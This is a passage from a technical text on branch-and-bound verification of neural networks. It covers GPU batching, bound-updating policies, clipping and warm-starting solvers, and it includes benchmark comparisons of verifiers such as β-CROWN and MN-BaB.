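A single row makes poor use of a GPU. In the network with 1,000 inputs and five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the GPU reads about 5 million weights to do about 5 million multiplications. With 400 rows, it can do 2 billion multiplications after reading the same weights. Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026), in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, measured the effect on linear programs that share a constraint matrix. On an Nvidia RTX 4500 Ada, the matrix products took about 0.03 milliseconds for batches of both 32 and 512 programs, but beyond 512 the time rose with the batch size.

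The verifier can also batch over neurons, because the limits of neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other. Each limit adds a row to the batch, so lower and upper limits for 100 neurons in 200 subproblems make 40,000 rows. In their 2021 tests, De Palma and colleagues computed up to 45,000 bounds at once when they updated intermediate bounds. They point out that these operations closely match the forward and backward passes of training, so a verifier can use existing deep-learning software, including its fast routines for convolutions.

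Simplex solvers are much harder to batch because each linear program needs its own sequence of steps. De Palma and colleagues instead used six CPU cores to run Gurobi on different subproblems in parallel.

### From selection to storage

The 2020 verifier of Xu and colleagues runs the usual branch-and-bound loop on a batch of subproblems at a time. It takes up to n open subproblems from a store, splits each one, bounds all the children together, and adds the children it couldn't close to the store.

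Xu and colleagues set n to 400 for the Base network and 200 for the Wide and Deep networks, on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti with 11 GB of memory. BaDNB, the 2021 verifier by De Palma and colleagues, works similarly, with n between 100 and 1,600, and always picks the subproblems with the lowest bounds.

Suppose the verifier splits 400 subproblems and 500 of the 800 children close. The other 300 go back, so the store shrinks by 100. If fewer than half the children close, the store grows. Xu and colleagues limited the store to 12,000 subproblems because of GPU memory. If no child ever closed, a search with n = 400 would reach this limit after 38 batches. The verifier then switches to linear programming on the CPU, which handles the subproblems one by one or on several cores. When it closes a subproblem this way, it tries the parent next, because closing the parent removes every subproblem below it.

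### The same search with and without batches

Xu and colleagues also ran their verifier on the same GPU while splitting only one subproblem at a time. The table gives average times per property.

| Problems | One at a time | In batches | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 94.1 s | 11.9 s | 7.9 |
| Base, medium | 361.5 s | 42.0 s | 8.6 |
| Base, hard | 1,384.2 s | 633.9 s | 2.2 |
| Wide | 736.6 s | 375.2 s | 2.0 |
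| Deep | 287.3 s | 81.6 s | 3.5 |

The one-hour limit probably hides part of the benefit on the harder problems, since no run can count for more than 3,600 seconds. Even with batches, the verifier timed out on 13% of the hard Base problems, and these timeouts account for about 468 seconds of the 634-second average.

Without optimised slopes, the verifier's bounds were so loose that it was slower than the older linear-programming verifier on all five sets, even when it processed subproblems in batches. Optimising the slopes made it 2 to 10 times faster than the older verifier, even without batches.

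The team also tested the verifier without a GPU, on one to eight CPU cores. Adding cores reduced the time less than proportionally, and eight cores were still much slower than one core with the GPU, especially on the Wide and Deep networks. Even a single core without the GPU beat the older verifier by a large margin, so the GPU explains only part of the difference between the two in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison.

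Tests like these are useful because a new verifier's speedup may come only from running more work in parallel. *FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies robustness to changes in a few pixels, describes batching as routine and does not present it as a contribution. To measure its algorithm without batching, it repeats some tests with a batch size of 1 on a single GPU.

### A simple cost model

Suppose a batch of k subproblems takes

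F + c·k

seconds. F is a fixed cost, such as the time to start each GPU operation, and c is the extra time per subproblem. The average time per subproblem is then c + F/k, so larger batches help until F/k is small compared with c. Memory sets the largest possible k. A search that bounds N subproblems in R batches takes R·F + N·c.

We can estimate F and c from the easy Base problems, which needed 2,589 branches on average, or about 1,295 splits. Splitting one subproblem at a time takes 1,295 steps. With batches of up to 400, the verifier can finish in 11 steps, splitting 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 subproblems in the first nine and the rest in the last two. If we assume the tree is the same size in both cases and ignore the extra work at the root, fitting the model to the two measured times gives F ≈ 64 milliseconds and c ≈ 4.3 milliseconds.

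For the medium problems, the same values predict 336 seconds without batches and 41 seconds with them. The measured times were 361.5 and 42.0 seconds, so the model fits quite well.

On this GPU, the fixed time per batch, F, was therefore equal to the time for about 15 subproblems. It takes up half the time of a batch of 15, but only 2% for a batch of 800 children. This is why batches of 400 made the search only about eight times faster, not 400. Doubling the batch size again would have saved almost no time. A newer GPU may need larger batches, because faster arithmetic reduces c but not necessarily F.

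### When the final bound is a small part of the work

The time per subproblem, c, includes bounding f, choosing a split, updating intermediate bounds and testing for counterexamples. Suppose bounding f takes 2 milliseconds and everything else takes 4. If a new method bounds f 100 times faster, the total falls only from 6 milliseconds to 4.02, and the search is about 1.5 times faster if the tree stays the same size. A slightly looser bound could easily enlarge the tree enough to cancel this speedup.

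The 2021 tests by De Palma and colleagues show how large the other work can be. They compared fast linear bounds, taking the better of CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method, with 100 iterations of their proximal dual solver. Both versions updated the intermediate bounds in every subproblem and ran on an Nvidia Titan Xp, in batches of 300 for the Base network and 200 for the others. Dividing their average times by their average numbers of subproblems gives:

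| Network | Fast linear bounds | Proximal solver | Ratio | Lift needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.3 ms | 4.9 ms | 1.5 | 0.5 splits |
| Wide | 4.1 ms | 6.2 ms | 1.5 | 0.6 splits |
| Deep | 5.4 ms | 11.4 ms | 2.1 | 1.1 splits |

The team's timings of single bounds suggested that a dual solver would have to improve the bound about as much as ten splits would to make up for its extra running time. In the full search, an improvement worth about one split was enough, because both versions spent most of their time on the same other work. The two tests used different settings, but the differences were far too small to explain the change.

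Conversely, when a verifier does less other work, for example by computing intermediate bounds only at the root, the time for the final bound matters more, and the tighter method has to raise the bound more to justify its extra time.

### Where batches help less

Starting from the root, a search needs nine rounds of splitting before it has 400 open subproblems, and by then it has bounded 1,022 children. A smaller search never fills a batch of 400. A long search can also leave the GPU mostly idle if one child closes at every split, because only one subproblem is then open at a time and each batch contains just two children.

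When a property is violated, a batch may include subproblems that a sequential search would not have reached before finding the counterexample. Bounding them is wasted work, although it adds little time if the GPU would otherwise have been idle.

**Mixed subproblems.** Some subproblems need more iterations than others. Suppose that in a batch of 100, 90 subproblems would close after 5 iterations and 10 need 50. Running each subproblem only as long as it needs would take 950 iterations in total, but running the whole batch for 50 takes 5,000. De Palma and colleagues note that it isn't clear in advance how tight the bounds need to be for a mixed batch. BaDNB uses one iteration count for the whole batch and decides whether to raise it based on the subproblem with the lowest bound.

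Blin and colleagues reduce this waste by moving finished problems to the end of the matrix and leaving them out of later multiplications. This saves arithmetic, but the GPU may still be underused when only a few problems remain.

Methods that optimise a variable for every neuron need to keep those variables in memory for every subproblem. In the network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, one slope per ReLU takes only 20 kilobytes. If every intermediate bound has its own slopes for all earlier ReLUs, there can be 20 million, which take 80 megabytes. Adam also needs a gradient and two running averages for each slope, which brings the total to 320 megabytes per subproblem. A GPU with 11 gigabytes could then hold only about 34 subproblems. Tightening can therefore slow a search both by adding work to each subproblem and by making the batches smaller.

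Some steps, such as solving exact linear programs, still run on the CPU, and the GPU may have to wait for them. Blin and colleagues warn that moving data between the CPU and GPU can make a simple batched implementation very inefficient. They also found no general rule for the best batch size, which depends on the matrix, the GPU and the software. Their solver times a few matrix products before the search and picks the batch size with the most multiplications per second.

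**Subproblems of different shapes.** A neural network has the same layers in every subproblem, but a general linear program can change shape when a solver removes variables that a split has fixed. *B³-PWL* (Guan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) handles this by cutting each matrix into tiles of equal size, dropping the all-zero tiles, and processing the rest together. The CPU selects the subproblems and manages the tree, while the GPU solves the linear programs, with separate step sizes and stopping tests for each one. On 43 optimisation problems with piecewise-linear functions, the solver was on average 9.25 times faster than Nvidia's cuOpt, which solves the linear programs in its main search tree on the CPU. The comparison is between complete solvers, so batching may account for only part of the difference.

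### GEAR: more boxes per second, looser bounds

*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies backward linear bounds to general optimisation problems, whose formulas may include products, logarithms and sines. It splits the ranges of the variables, so its subproblems are boxes. Its bound on each box is looser than a linear program would give, but it can bound thousands of boxes in one GPU step.

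GEAR adjusts its batch size during the search. It starts with two boxes and doubles the number as long as the last batch was full and the program has reserved less than 45% of the GPU's memory. If it runs out of memory, it returns the boxes to the queue and permanently halves the batch size.

On an Nvidia RTX 5090, with a limit of 180 seconds per problem, GEAR solved 421 of 505 problems. Gurobi, the best of the six other global solvers, solved 401 on a 16-thread CPU. But GEAR solved 293 of its 421 problems at the root, so batching boxes can't explain most of its successes. The other 128 needed a median of 318 boxes. A search that starts from one box and doubles its batch each time reaches that number in its ninth batch. Only five of the solved problems needed 100,000 boxes or more.

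GEAR also takes a few seconds to start. On problems that both GEAR and another global solver could finish, GEAR's median times were 4 to 29 seconds, depending on problem size, compared with 0.03 to 0.06 seconds for the fastest other solver. GEAR overtook Gurobi in the number of problems solved only after 35 seconds.

GEAR failed to solve the problem eq6_1 even though it processed subproblems faster than Gurobi, because its bounds were too loose. It bounded 3 million boxes within the 180-second limit, or at least 17,000 per second, but its lower bound was still −165, while its best solution had a value of 670.69. Gurobi solved the problem in 70 seconds with 830,000 nodes, or about 12,000 per second.

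GEAR also lost to Gurobi or SCIP, an open-source solver, on 16 problems with many products of variables, such as models of water networks. It first searched with linear programs on the CPU, at a median of 27 nodes per second, and then passed the open subproblems to the GPU. The looser bounds on the GPU closed a median of only 0.74% of the remaining gap. Gurobi processed between 2,900 and 40,000 nodes per second on these problems, using linear programs that started from earlier solutions.

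Linear programs can therefore be fast enough on a CPU when they are small. The Base, Wide and Deep networks that De Palma and colleagues tested have thousands of ReLUs, so each linear program is large. Gurobi took between 0.19 and 0.92 seconds per subproblem, even with six cores, and batched bounds have a much bigger speed advantage on these networks.

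## Updating intermediate bounds after a split

A child subproblem can inherit all of its parent's intermediate bounds, which remain valid after a split. Inheriting takes no time, but the verifier may then keep relaxing ReLUs that the split has made stable. Recomputing these bounds tightens the relaxation and usually shrinks the tree, but it can take longer than bounding f.

### Which limits a split can tighten

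Neurons in layers after k may depend on the output of a ReLU in layer k, so splitting that ReLU can tighten all of their bounds.

The earlier one-input network with two hidden layers shows how much updating intermediate bounds can help. Its input x is between −1 and 1, its first hidden layer gives z = ReLU(x) − 0.3·x + 0.1, and its output is g = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) − 0.9. With CROWN's slopes, the limits on z at the root were −0.6 and 0.8, and the bound on g was −0.2.

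Now the verifier splits ReLU(x). For x ≥ 0, z equals 0.7·x + 0.1 and lies between 0.1 and 0.8. For x < 0, z equals 0.1 − 0.3·x and lies between 0.1 and 0.4. If the verifier recomputes the limits on z, it finds that ReLU(z) is stable in both children. The bound on g is then exactly 0.1, and the search ends after three subproblems.

If the search keeps the root's limits on z, it also keeps the old upper line for ReLU(z), and both children still have a bound of −0.2. It then has to split ReLU(z) in each child, which makes seven subproblems in total. The total work is about equal in this case. A search that updates the limits bounds g three times and computes two new limits on z in each child, while a search that keeps them bounds g seven times.

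A split can also affect neurons in the same layer or earlier ones, because it excludes some inputs. For example, suppose the network inputs x1 and x2 are between −1 and 1, and a first-layer neuron has input x1 + x2 − 1. In the child where x1 + x2 − 1 is at least 0, x1 cannot be negative, so another first-layer neuron with input x1 becomes stable. Plain back-substitution does not detect this, because it computes the bounds on x1 without using the constraint on the split neuron.

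### How many bounds an update takes

After a split, each neuron in a later hidden layer needs a new lower and upper bound. De Palma and colleagues tested their policies on Base, Wide and Deep, the three CIFAR-10 networks in the OVAL benchmark. Base has hidden layers of 2,048, 1,024 and 100 neurons, so a split in the first layer requires 2·(1,024 + 100) = 2,248 new bounds in each child. Wide has hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, and Deep has three of 2,048 followed by one of 512 and one of 100.

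| Layer of the split | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,248 | 4,296 | 9,416 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 5,320 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,224 |
| 4 | – | – | 200 |
| 5 | – | – | 0 |

These are upper limits on the work because the verifier can skip any ReLU that is stable in the parent. Such a ReLU stays stable in the child, so its exact range no longer affects the relaxation.

Computing thousands of extra bounds adds relatively little time if the verifier is slow to bound f. BaBSR, the 2020 verifier of Bunel and colleagues, solved a linear program for f in every subproblem. In the 2021 tests, Gurobi took at least 0.19 seconds on average to do this, so spending a few milliseconds on fast linear bounds for the hidden neurons made little difference. Once dual solvers and backward linear bounds had also cut the time for f to milliseconds, the update became a large part of the total time.

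### What each verifier recomputes

| Verifier | Method for the limits | Limits that change after a split |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSR (2020) | Better of interval bounds and Wong–Kolter | All later layers |
| BaDNB (2021) | Better of CROWN and Wong–Kolter | None beyond the split itself |
| β-CROWN (2021) | Optimised slopes | The split neuron only |
| MN-BaB (2022) | Optimised slopes and multipliers | All later layers |
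| Clip-and-Verify (2025) | Stored linear functions | Any layer, with extra work on selected neurons |

In the β-CROWN paper, Wang and colleagues describe how to optimise all the intermediate bounds jointly with the bound on f, giving each limit its own slopes and split multipliers. For the networks they tested, they found this too slow to repeat during the search, so they optimised the intermediate bounds once, at the root, and afterwards updated only the bounds of the neurons they split. For instance, a neuron with the condition z ≥ 0 gets a lower limit of 0. They write that this approach loosens the relaxation but lets the verifier explore many more subproblems, which is better overall for most models.

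Even at the root, separate slopes for every intermediate bound would take too much memory, so Wang and colleagues share them among all neurons in a layer. In the network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, this reduces the number of slopes from 20 million to 20,000. Sharing doesn't reduce the arithmetic much, because each bound still needs its own backward pass.

Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, instead recompute the bounds for every layer after the split. Their verifier, MN-BaB, bounds hidden neurons by the same method as f, including constraints that link several neurons. It leaves the bounds for the split layer and earlier ones unchanged, because its bound on a neuron uses only constraints from the layers before it.

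This policy also affects how many subproblems fit on the GPU. A split near the output leaves few bounds to recompute, so Ferrari and colleagues use larger batches for splits in later layers. On one of their residual networks, the batch size ranges from 4 for splits in the first layer to 256 for splits in the last.

### Updating against keeping the root's bounds

De Palma and colleagues compared three policies in the same verifier. All three used the proximal dual solver for f and the same splitting rule. They ran on an Nvidia Titan Xp with 100 properties per network and a one-hour limit per property. The last column gives the average time divided by the average number of subproblems.

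| Network and policy | Average time | Subproblems | Timeouts | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, update with intervals and Wong–Kolter | 526.77 s | 94,959 | 11% | 5.5 ms |
| Base, update with CROWN and Wong–Kolter | 384.60 s | 56,824 | 7% | 6.8 ms |
| Base, root only | 329.46 s | 97,219 | 7% | 3.4 ms |
| Wide, update with intervals and Wong–Kolter | 245.67 s | 21,429 | 6% | 11.5 ms |
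| Wide, update with CROWN and Wong–Kolter | 248.23 s | 15,750 | 6% | 15.8 ms |
| Wide, root only | 230.30 s | 43,953 | 6% | 5.2 ms |
| Deep, update with intervals and Wong–Kolter | 31.46 s | 1,704 | 0% | 18.5 ms |
| Deep, update with CROWN and Wong–Kolter | 17.95 s | 490 | 0% | 36.6 ms |
| Deep, root only | 11.41 s | 534 | 0% | 21.4 ms |

The root-only runs also used CROWN and Wong–Kolter's method, so the second and third rows for each network differ only in when the verifier computes the limits. Keeping the root's limits reduced average time by 14% on Base, 7% on Wide and 36% on Deep. On Wide, the number of subproblems nearly tripled, which offset almost all the time saved on each one.

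Timeouts make the relative speedup from keeping the root's bounds look smaller. On Base, seven timeouts at 3,600 seconds add 252 seconds to the average under both policies. The other properties add about 133 seconds with updates and 77 without. On Wide, they add 32 and 14 seconds, respectively. If the same properties timed out under both policies, keeping the root's bounds cut the time on the solved ones by about 40% on Base and more than half on Wide. But it didn't reduce the number of timeouts, so the hardest properties may benefit more from updates than the easier ones do.

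The subproblem counts on Base and Wide probably overstate how much the old limits enlarge a finished tree, because they include unfinished searches, in which a faster verifier processes more subproblems. On Deep, where every search finished, the tree grew by only 9%, while the time per subproblem fell by 42%. Both times per subproblem on Deep are high partly because the searches are short, so the fixed overhead is spread over few subproblems.

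Verification time also depends on how the verifier computes the updated bounds. De Palma and colleagues write that replacing interval bounds with CROWN reduced verification time on all three networks, but their figures show a slight increase on Wide. The tighter bounds removed about a quarter of the subproblems there, but each remaining one took 37% longer. On Deep, they removed more than two thirds of the subproblems, and verification time clearly fell.

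### Choosing splits that need less updating

A verifier that updates its intermediate bounds after a split can save time by splitting in later layers. De Palma and colleagues saw this effect by accident when they changed BaBSR's splitting rule to favour splits that help both child subproblems. On Deep, the new rule chose earlier layers more often. The average number of subproblems fell from 15,443 to 13,573, but the time for each rose from about 15 to 19 milliseconds, so the average search time rose from 234 to 256 seconds.

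Ferrari and colleagues build this cost into the choice. Splitting rules usually give each ReLU a score that estimates how much splitting it would raise the bound. Their cost-adjusted branching divides this score by the arithmetic needed to bound the resulting subproblem, and picks the ReLU with the highest result. For a split in layer k, the cost is

2·(d_{k+1}·C_{k+1} + … + d_L·C_L),

where d_i is the number of neurons in layer i, C_i is the cost of back-substitution from that layer to the inputs, and L is the output layer.

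In the network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, a split in layer 1 requires about 4,000 passes, one in layer 4 about 1,600, and one in layer 5 only 2. A ReLU in layer 1 therefore needs a score about 2.5 times as high as one in layer 4 to be chosen over it, and a ReLU in layer 4 needs a score about 800 times as high as one in layer 5. As a result, the rule can strongly favour splits that achieve very little.

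Suppose one split raises the bound by 0.1 and takes 10 units of computation per child, while another raises it by 0.02 and takes 1 unit per child. The rule ranks the second split higher because it gains twice as much per unit. This is the right choice if the bound has to rise by only 0.02, since the second split takes 2 units in total and the first takes 20. If the bound has to rise by 0.1, the second kind of split needs five layers, or 62 children, and takes 62 units, while the first still takes 20. Dividing by the computation per child ignores how weak splits multiply the number of later subproblems. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that the true amount of computation includes those later steps, but found the amount for the next step alone to be a good approximation.

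Their measurements support the rule on the networks they tried. They ran MN-BaB on two residual networks with the same architecture, using 100 images for each network, an RTX 2080 Ti and a limit of 600 seconds per image. The second network had stronger regularisation, which makes a network easier to verify.

| Network and splitting score | Proved, time without cost adjustment | Proved, time with it |
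|---|---|---|
| ResNet6-A, BaBSR score | 47%, 212.8 s | 48%, 202.7 s |
| ResNet6-A, MN-BaB's own score | 51%, 186.4 s | 55%, 170.7 s |
| ResNet6-B, BaBSR score | 63%, 65.5 s | 65%, 51.1 s |
| ResNet6-B, MN-BaB's own score | 65%, 52.0 s | 67%, 37.8 s |

The averages include timeouts, which make the improvement look smaller. The adjusted rule with MN-BaB's own score was faster on every property that needed splitting, with an average speedup of about 50%. A verifier that keeps the root's bounds would not get a comparable speedup from the rule, because a split then takes about the same amount of computation in every layer.

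### Solving an optimisation problem for each limit

The tightest way to update a bound is to solve an optimisation problem for it. *Optimisation-based bound tightening*, a standard technique in global optimisation, minimises and then maximises one variable over the relaxation and uses the two results as that variable's new bounds. For a ReLU network, this takes two linear programs per unstable neuron. A verifier can also use mixed-integer programs, which represent each earlier ReLU exactly with a binary variable, so the bounds are exact once the solver finishes.

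On two robustly trained networks, Wang and colleagues confirmed that tighter intermediate bounds help a linear program bound f. The program's bounds on f were much better with intermediate bounds from CROWN than with those from Wong and Kolter's method, and better still when the team optimised the slopes used to compute the intermediate bounds.

They also used mixed-integer programs to tighten intermediate bounds on four small fully connected MNIST networks with five or eight layers of 100 or 200 neurons. Gurobi computed some of these bounds before the search, using 16 processor threads and 80% of the time budget, and β-CROWN then ran branch and bound. On the smallest network, this combination proved 69.9% of 1,000 images robust in an average of 102 seconds. PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes groups of neurons together and doesn't split, proved 51.0% in 159 seconds.

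That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tighter limits from the effect of splitting. Wang and colleagues say the limits are quite helpful on these networks, but that computing them this way isn't practical for much larger ones.

Computing exact intermediate bounds again after every split would be even less practical. If each linear program took 0.19 seconds, Gurobi's average per subproblem on Base, computing the 2,248 bounds after a first-layer split would take about seven minutes per child. This overestimates the time, because stable neurons need no linear program and the programs for earlier layers are smaller. But a fast update on Base adds only a few milliseconds, so computing exact bounds in every subproblem would be too slow even if it took much less than seven minutes.

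### Reusing the linear functions from the root

Clip-and-Verify (Zhou et al., 2025) tightens intermediate bounds without repeating back-substitution. At the root, back-substitution gives every hidden neuron linear lower and upper bounds on its input z. Most verifiers keep only the minimum of the lower bound and the maximum of the upper bound. Clip-and-Verify stores the linear functions and, after a split, recomputes the minimum and maximum over a smaller set of inputs.

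The earlier split adds the condition x1 + x2 ≥ 1. If a later neuron has the stored lower function 2·x1 + x2 − 0.5, the function's minimum over the original box is −3.5. Shrinking the box to fit the condition, which Zhou and colleagues call *relaxed clipping*, raises the minimum to −0.5. After shrinking the box once, the verifier can re-evaluate every neuron's functions.

*Complete clipping* instead applies the exact method for choosing a split multiplier to the neuron's stored function. The minimum is then 0.5, so the neuron becomes stable. Complete clipping is a small version of optimisation-based bound tightening that uses one stored function in place of the whole relaxation.

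Complete clipping solves a separate problem for each limit, so on large networks Zhou and colleagues apply it only to the neurons that seem most important for the bound on f, as ranked by BaBSR's splitting score. The other neurons get their limits from relaxed clipping.

For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable, propagating the bounds again can take 10 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds for re-evaluating stored functions, according to the paper. These times evidently depend on the setup, since in the 2021 tests on Wide, a network with the same layer sizes, a whole subproblem took 16 milliseconds on average, including updates with CROWN.

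Stored functions don't replace a full update, because they still contain the root's relaxation. In the network with output g, the root's functions for z are 0.7·x + 0.1 below and 0.2·x + 0.6 above. Re-evaluating them gives the exact limits in one child but not in the other:

| Policy | Limits on z for x ≥ 0 | Limits on z for x < 0 | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the root's limits | −0.6 to 0.8 | −0.6 to 0.8 | 7 |
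| Re-evaluate stored functions | 0.1 to 0.8 | −0.6 to 0.6 | 5 |
| Recompute | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 3 |

For x < 0, the split ReLU outputs 0, but the stored lower function still replaces it with x. However, clipping can give tighter bounds on other problems because it can use split conditions that plain back-substitution ignores.

### Removing inputs that are already proved

When a verifier splits the input box instead of the ReLUs, it can also use clipping to remove parts of a subproblem that are already verified. The linear lower bound on f may be positive on part of a subproblem even though its minimum over the whole subproblem is negative. The property holds on that part, so the verifier only needs to work on the rest.

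In the two-input network with output f = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the root's function is 0.5 − x1. It proves the property wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so the verifier can shrink the range of x1 to [0.5, 1]. Both hidden neurons then have limits of −0.5 and 2, and their new upper lines give

f ≥ 1.7 − 1.6·x1 ≥ 0.1.

Two bounds on f prove the property without any split, while ReLU splitting needed five bounds. In the full algorithm, Zhou and colleagues split the box first and then clip each half using the parent's function. This often removes more than clipping the parent box would.

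The table compares relaxed clipping alone with complete clipping on three benchmarks from the verification competition. These include lsnc, which contains neural controllers, and nn4sys, which contains networks used in computer systems. Both methods proved the same number of properties on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping | Tree smaller by a factor of | Time per subproblem longer by a factor of |
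|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 98 s, 66.4 million | 84 s, 5.3 million | 12.4 | 10.7 |
| ACAS Xu | 150 s, 2.6 million | 169 s, 1.5 million | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| nn4sys | 1,166 s, 2.3 million | 2,846 s, 2.1 million | 1.07 | 2.6 |

Complete clipping was faster than relaxed clipping only on lsnc, the one benchmark where it cut the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increased the time per subproblem. On nn4sys, it left 7% fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long overall. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN needed 142 million subproblems on lsnc, 7.2 million on ACAS Xu and 4.4 million on nn4sys. Relaxed clipping alone removed about half of them or more.

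On harder problems, the extra tightening can determine whether the search finishes. For a neural controller of a two-dimensional quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping timed out after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged the region to verify, only complete clipping finished, taking 29 hours.

The gains with ReLU splitting were smaller. This table gives the number of properties proved and the average time for each, with and without complete clipping, using β-CROWN on the same hardware.

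| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20, 29.4 s | 22, 28.2 s |
| cifar10-resnet | 60, 9.2 s | 63, 6.1 s |
| cifar100 | 119, 8.2 s | 126, 6.6 s |
| tinyimagenet | 135, 8.7 s | 140, 9.5 s |

Clipping proved 17 more properties in total. Each version's average covers only the properties it proved, so proving additional hard ones can raise the average, as may have happened on tinyimagenet. These results show that updating intermediate bounds during the search can help a verifier if each update is fast enough. This is consistent with the 2021 finding that full updates with CROWN were too slow to be worthwhile.

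## Starting a child's bound from its parent's solution

An iterative solver may take 100 or more steps to find good multipliers for one subproblem. A child differs from its parent by a single split, so the parent's multipliers are often close to the best ones for the child. With a warm start, the solver begins from those multipliers instead of repeating the same steps in every subproblem. The benefit accumulates with depth. At 100 steps per subproblem, a subproblem 20 splits deep builds on up to 2,000 earlier steps.

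Suppose the one-input network whose best slope is α = 0.3 is part of a larger network, and the verifier splits a ReLU in a part that uses other inputs. If a child copies its parent's slope, the verifier doesn't have to repeat the three gradient steps that brought α from CROWN's slope of 1 down to 0.25, and can use those steps on the neurons that the split affects.

### The first bound in each child

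In Lagrangian decomposition, any multipliers ρ give a valid bound, so the parent's multipliers also give a valid bound for the child. The bound has a separate minimum for each unstable ReLU, taken over a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). A split reduces only one of these triangles, to the edge from (0, 0) to (u, u) for the child with z ≥ 0 and to the edge from (l, 0) to (0, 0) for the child with z < 0. A minimum over part of a region is never lower than the minimum over all of it, so the child's first bound is at least as high as the parent's. This still holds with tighter intermediate bounds, because they shrink the triangles further.

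A child's bound can start looser than its parent's if the verifier recomputes the intermediate bounds and some of them get looser, which can happen when a fixed rule picks a different slope. Keeping the tighter of the old and new intermediate bounds prevents this. The solver also has to pass on the multipliers that gave the parent's best bound, because those from its last iteration may give a looser one.

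If the other limits stay the same, at least one child starts with exactly the parent's bound, because the minimum over the triangle lies at a corner and every corner belongs to at least one child. The solver has to change the multipliers to raise that child's bound.

In the two-input network, neither child's bound initially improves on the root's. The root's best multipliers are 0.5 for both neurons. With these multipliers, the corners (−2, 0) and (2, 2) are equally good, and each child keeps one of them.

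| Subproblem | Bound with the parent's multipliers | Bound with multipliers from new back-substitution | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 < 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a1 ≥ 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

For a1 < 0, starting afresh is better because new back-substitution gives the multipliers 0 and 0.5, which close the subproblem immediately. De Palma and colleagues use CROWN's multipliers only at the root and the parent's everywhere else. A verifier could evaluate both starting points in each child and keep the better one, which would take little time compared with 100 iterations. Back-substitution finds the optimum in every subproblem of this small network, so inherited multipliers cannot improve the bound. In deeper networks, where the iterations improve on CROWN, a fresh start would lose the parent's improvement.

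### Copying slopes and split multipliers

A verifier that optimises slopes and split multipliers (β) can copy both from the parent to the child. Copying is safe because any slopes from 0 to 1 and any non-negative β give a valid bound. The parent has no multiplier for the new split, and the obvious starting value for it is zero.

With β = 0, however, the first bound can be worse than the parent's. Take f = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1. With α = 0, the parent's bound is 0. In the child with x ≥ 0, the ReLU becomes x, whose minimum over the whole box is −1. A linear program could keep the parent's constraints and add the split, so a zero multiplier would leave the bound unchanged. Back-substitution instead replaces the ReLU's relaxation with an exact linear function, and loses the lower line that gave the parent its bound.

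A different starting value for β can restore that bound. Suppose the ReLU has a positive weight c during back-substitution, so its relaxation in the parent gives z the coefficient α·c. In the child with z ≥ 0, the coefficient is c − β, which equals the parent's when β = (1 − α)·c. In the child with z < 0, the coefficient is β, so β = α·c matches the parent's. The rest of the calculation is then identical to the parent's. In the example, β = 1 restores the bound to 0.

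If the weight is negative, the parent used the upper line, and no non-negative β reproduces that line's slope. The verifier can still keep the parent's bound, which also holds for the child, until the optimisation finds a better one.

Copying β also helps when one round of optimisation is too short to detect a contradiction. In the earlier example with the conditions x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5, the settings of Wang and colleagues raised β1 only to about 0.83, too little to close the empty subproblem for c = 0.5. Children that copy this value need about four more steps to reach β1 = 1, where the bound is 0 and they can be closed, whereas children that start from zero stop at about 0.83 again and stay open.

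### Restarting the simplex method

Simplex solvers use warm starts too. They store a *basis*, which identifies the constraints that determine the current corner. If only the objective changes, as it does between the nine output bounds for one image, the old corner still satisfies every constraint, so the solver can continue from there.

A split changes the constraints but not the objective. The root's solution for the two-input network has a1 = 1, which violates the constraint a1 < 0 in one child. But the old basis's multipliers are still valid, so the dual simplex algorithm can start from the parent's bound and raise it until the corner satisfies the new constraint. This usually takes far fewer steps than solving the linear program from scratch, although each step takes as long as before.

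Warm starts work less well if the verifier also tightens the intermediate bounds. The slopes of the upper lines, u/(u − l), then change in many constraints at once, and the solver may have to repair the parent's basis before using it. Lagrangian decomposition avoids this problem because any ρ is valid whatever the intermediate bounds are. But simplex reaches the exact optimum without a step size, while a gradient method needs one that suits the unknown distance from its starting point to the optimum.

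### Smaller steps from a better start

To bound single images, De Palma and colleagues started their supergradient solvers from CROWN and decreased the step size from 0.01 to 0.0001. In branch-and-bound, they started from the parent's multipliers, so they reduced the initial step size to 0.001 and kept the final one at 0.0001.

They changed the proximal solver in a similar way. It divides each update by the weight of its penalty, which rose from 10 to 500 in the single-bound tests but stayed at 100 in the search. The first update in the search was therefore a tenth as large for the same difference between the copies. They also turned off momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next.

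Large steps are risky after a warm start. In the child with a1 ≥ 0, the inherited multipliers are already optimal and give a bound of −0.5. One supergradient step of size 0.25 lowers the bound to −1, while a step of size 0.025 lowers it only to −0.55.

Steps can also be too small. In the child with a1 < 0, if the second multiplier stays at 0.5, the bound is 0.5 − 2ρ1, so ρ1 has to fall from 0.5 to 0.25 before the child can close. Over 160 iterations of Adam, a step size that falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 can move ρ1 by only about 0.09, so closing the branch would take three generations of subproblems. A step size that starts at 0.01 could move ρ1 by about 0.8, enough to close the child without splitting it further. Multipliers in a real network may be much smaller or larger, so this example doesn't show that the published step sizes were too small.

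### What the verifier has to store

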